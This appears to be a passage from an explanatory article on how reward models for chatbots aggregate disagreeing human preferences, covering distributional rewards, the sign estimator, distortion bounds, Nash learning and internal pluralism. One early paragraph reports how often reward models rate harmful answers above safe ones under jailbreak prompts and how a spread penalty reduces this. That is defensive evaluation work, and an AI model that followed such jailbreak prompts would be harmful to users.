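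They tested both versions on comparisons from Anthropic, which had asked some annotators to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not show which instruction applied. They then calculated r², the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data was a correct sign that it mixed different standards.

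The spread can also help a reward model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The version with a fixed list of scores did so for 32% when it used the average score. When the researchers penalized answers with a wide spread, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

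That penalty suits answers that some people find harmful. But if the scores for the Pell Grant information are widely spread because a few students value it highly, the penalty would make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grants. The impossibility result also still applies when developers estimate a distribution. The estimate can show them where people disagree, but not always which answer has the higher mean.

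### Why strong preferences count for too little

Aouad and colleagues look for conditions under which pooled comparisons reveal the order of the mean scores. They treat each person's score for an answer as a weighted sum of the answer's features, with weights that differ from person to person, and try to recover the average weights.

If the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution, the usual fit recovers the direction of a distorted average of people's weights. This average multiplies each person's weights by that person's average value of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they choose one of the two answers. p(1 − p) is highest when the person is equally likely to choose either answer and close to zero when they are nearly certain, so people with strong preferences count for too little.

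To apply this to the walnut example, suppose recipes vary in how many walnuts they contain, and the difference between two recipes has a standard deviation of 1. The majority's weight on walnuts is +1 and the minority's is −10. The average p(1 − p) is then 0.207 for someone in the majority and 0.039 for someone in the minority. Multiplying by the weights shows that each person in the minority affects the fit 1.9 times as much as someone in the majority, rather than ten times. Since 0.3 × 1.9 is less than 0.7, the fitted weight on walnuts is still positive.

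By Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's total influence levels off as their preference gets stronger, so even an infinitely strong preference would count only about 1.9 times as much as a weight of 1. They write that in the limit the fit ignores the people who care most strongly, but this is true of the multiplier, not of total influence.

The distortion can occur even when people's deviations from the average balance exactly. Suppose half of all readers give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, and the other half give accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The first half has stronger preferences, so it has less influence on the usual fit, which gives brevity a positive weight 23% as large as the weight on accuracy.

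### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose choosing the scores that correctly predict the most choices, as Manski's maximum score estimator does. They call this the sign estimator because only the sign of each score gap matters.

It requires people's gaps to be symmetric around the mean gap, so that a person who is above the mean by some amount is as common as one who is below it by the same amount. The proof pairs up these people. If the mean gap is g and two people differ from it by +e and −e, their average choice probability is

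[F(g + e) + F(g − e)] / 2

If g is 0, the average is exactly one half, because F(e) and F(−e) add up to 1. Raising g raises both terms, so the average is above one half when g is positive and below it when g is negative. For example, if the mean gap is 0.5 and two people have gaps of 3.5 and −2.5, their choice probabilities are 97% and 8%, which average 52%. In every pair, people therefore choose the option with the higher mean score more than half the time, so no other scores can predict more choices correctly than the true mean scores.

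The walnut example violates this assumption because people deviate from the mean of −2.3 by either +3.3 or −7.7. The sign estimator would also choose walnuts, since they win 51% of comparisons.

Even with symmetry, the method needs as much data as Manski's. The angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. Finding the exact best weights is also computationally hard in general. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump in the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

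They tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another. The researchers fitted weights to each persona, treated these as the truth and generated choices from them. The usual fit's weights were 63° from the true average and ordered about 12% of pairs differently from it. The sign estimator's weights were 41° away and ordered about 8% of pairs differently.

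The improvement occurred even though the personas' weights did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas twelvefold, the sign estimator's advantage grew, with 11% of pairs in the wrong order compared with 18%. However, 200 people simulated by a language model may not disagree the way real people do. The angles also make the problem look worse than it is for typical answers. If feature differences were equally likely to point in every direction, a 63° error would reverse 35% of pairs.

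### How far from the best average a method can fall

Without symmetry, the loss can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by dividing the best achievable mean score by the mean score of what a method chooses. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations.

They assume that every score lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with logistic noise. Let B be the largest possible gap in units of the noise scale. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

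(B/2) · (1 + e^−B) / (1 − e^−B)

This is 1.08 for B = 1, 2.5 for B = 5 and 5.0 for B = 10.

Their proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best option. For B = 10, suppose 30% of people score option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 70% score a at 0 and every other option at 0.092. The minority almost always chooses a, and the majority chooses it 29% of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the remaining options, so comparisons between them also split evenly.

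With one comparison per person, the data are coin flips, and no method can identify option a. If there are many options, a method will almost certainly pick another one, with a mean score of 0.064 instead of 0.30. The ratio of these means is 4.7, and it approaches 5 as the minority and the majority's small preference shrink together. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so the majority's weak preferences have nearly their full effect on the win rate, while the effect of the minority's strong preference is limited because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

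The ratio depends on where we put the zero, which we can't learn from comparisons. Adding 1 to every score in this example would change no choices but would lower the ratio from 4.7 to 1.2.

One method achieves the best possible guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the developers allow. To see why this limits the loss, let ℓ = (F(B) − 1/2)/B. For any scores u and v between 0 and 1,

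F(B(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ B(u/4 − ℓv)

Let u be a person's score for the Nash policy's answer and v their score for the answer from the policy with the highest mean. The left side is at least zero when averaged over people and answers, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. A quarter of the Nash policy's mean score is therefore at least ℓ times the best mean score. So the ratio of the best mean to the Nash policy's mean is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the bound above.

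The usual reward model has a weaker guarantee. If nothing keeps the policy near a reference, its worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to B and at most in proportion to B². If the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference, the distortion can grow exponentially. This can happen when people mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, rather than with each other. The fit may then put a and b in the wrong order because that matches the many comparisons with c more closely. If the reference policy almost never writes c, the trained policy has to choose between a and b, which the scores rank wrongly.

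These are worst cases, and a system that knows something about its users may avoid them. Suppose half of users give answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any single policy has a mean score of 0.5, but giving each person their preferred answer has a mean of 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap.

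They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. However, developers must choose the groups in advance, and the system needs data on who belongs to each one. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the original bound still applies.

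### Majorities and single labels

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend the usual fit by a different standard. They ask whether it ranks an answer first when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. The fit fails this test in the example with 60 and 40 people, where it ranks b above a. Xiao and colleagues argue that it passes under realistic conditions, because developers usually collect at most one label for each pair.

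If every pair has one label, an answer's total wins equal the number of opponents it has beaten. An answer that has beaten every opponent therefore has the most wins and ranks first. When several people have labeled the same pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their labels with the majority's choice. In the example, a would then have two wins, b one and c none, the same order as the mean scores.

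But one annotator's label may differ from what most people would choose. If a different, randomly selected person labeled each pair in the example, a would win both its comparisons only 36% of the time. The result guarantees that the fit respects the majority in the dataset, which may not be the majority of the population. Even a perfect majority rule would recommend walnuts to everyone, since 70% of people prefer them. Xiao and colleagues propose a further criterion of fairness between subgroups, which the usual fit fails.

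Some evidence suggests that reward models trained on single labels do worse where people can reasonably disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The study was small, and its annotators guessed other people's preferences instead of polling them.

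Padmakumar and colleagues then had a language model judge each training pair ten times and trained a new reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs on which these judgments agreed. The correlation for questions with several correct answers rose to 0.63. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated judgments may misrepresent the people they stand in for.

### Several values within one person

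One person can also have conflicting values. Suppose someone cooking for a group gives the walnut recipe +1 for taste and −10 for safety, and weights these 0.7 and 0.3. The total is −2.3, so with logistic noise they choose walnuts only 9% of the time. With the same numbers, the divided population chose them 51% of the time. The results differ because one person adds up the considerations before making a noisy choice, while pooling data combines choices that people have already made.

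Modeling a choice as a comparison of two hidden scores assumes that the person can reduce their values to a single total. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question that assumption for people helping to design an automated decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys or for assigning deliveries to food banks. In their model, a person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. Each priority gives a ranking of entire decision rules, not just individual decisions.

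When the person compares two options in a particular case, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. Call these totals f and g. The person is

- indifferent if f + g is below a threshold
- in conflict if f + g is above the threshold but the difference between f and g is small compared with f + g
- decided otherwise.

Flanigan and Si illustrate this with a runaway trolley. If it must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, the totals f and g are both about zero and the person choosing is indifferent. If it must hit either that person's mother or 1,000 strangers, f and g may both be large and nearly equal. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference f − g, so it predicts an even split in both cases. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of theirs, in which only this difference matters and each option can be judged on every priority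 in isolation.

If people can say that they are torn, the chance that they do so follows the earlier model of ties, except that the band around zero widens as the total evidence, f + g, grows. Suppose f and g are equal, the noise scale is 0.1, and the band extends 0.3 times f + g on either side of zero. The person says they are torn about 91% of the time when f + g is 1, but only 29% when it is 0.2.

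People who are torn but have to choose might follow their most important priority, favor one side out of habit or pick at random. When Flanigan and Si simulated such behavior, a learner that expected ordinary noise lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and a little on others. The learner needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report indecision. Such a report shows that the evidence is nearly balanced, which a forced choice can't show because it looks the same whether the person was torn or certain.

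Pairwise comparisons may not reveal some priorities. Suppose someone wants two equally needy food banks to receive equal shares of all deliveries. If we ask which one should get a particular delivery, the answer depends on where the others went. Without that information, the person has no reason to prefer either, and their choices split evenly. The fitted gap between the two scores is zero, which is also consistent with a rule that sends every delivery to the same food bank. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because each one leaves out the other deliveries.

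Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and interpreting their comparisons in light of those statements. Someone would still have to turn a phrase such as "a fair share" into a formula, and the person who used it may not know which formula they mean.
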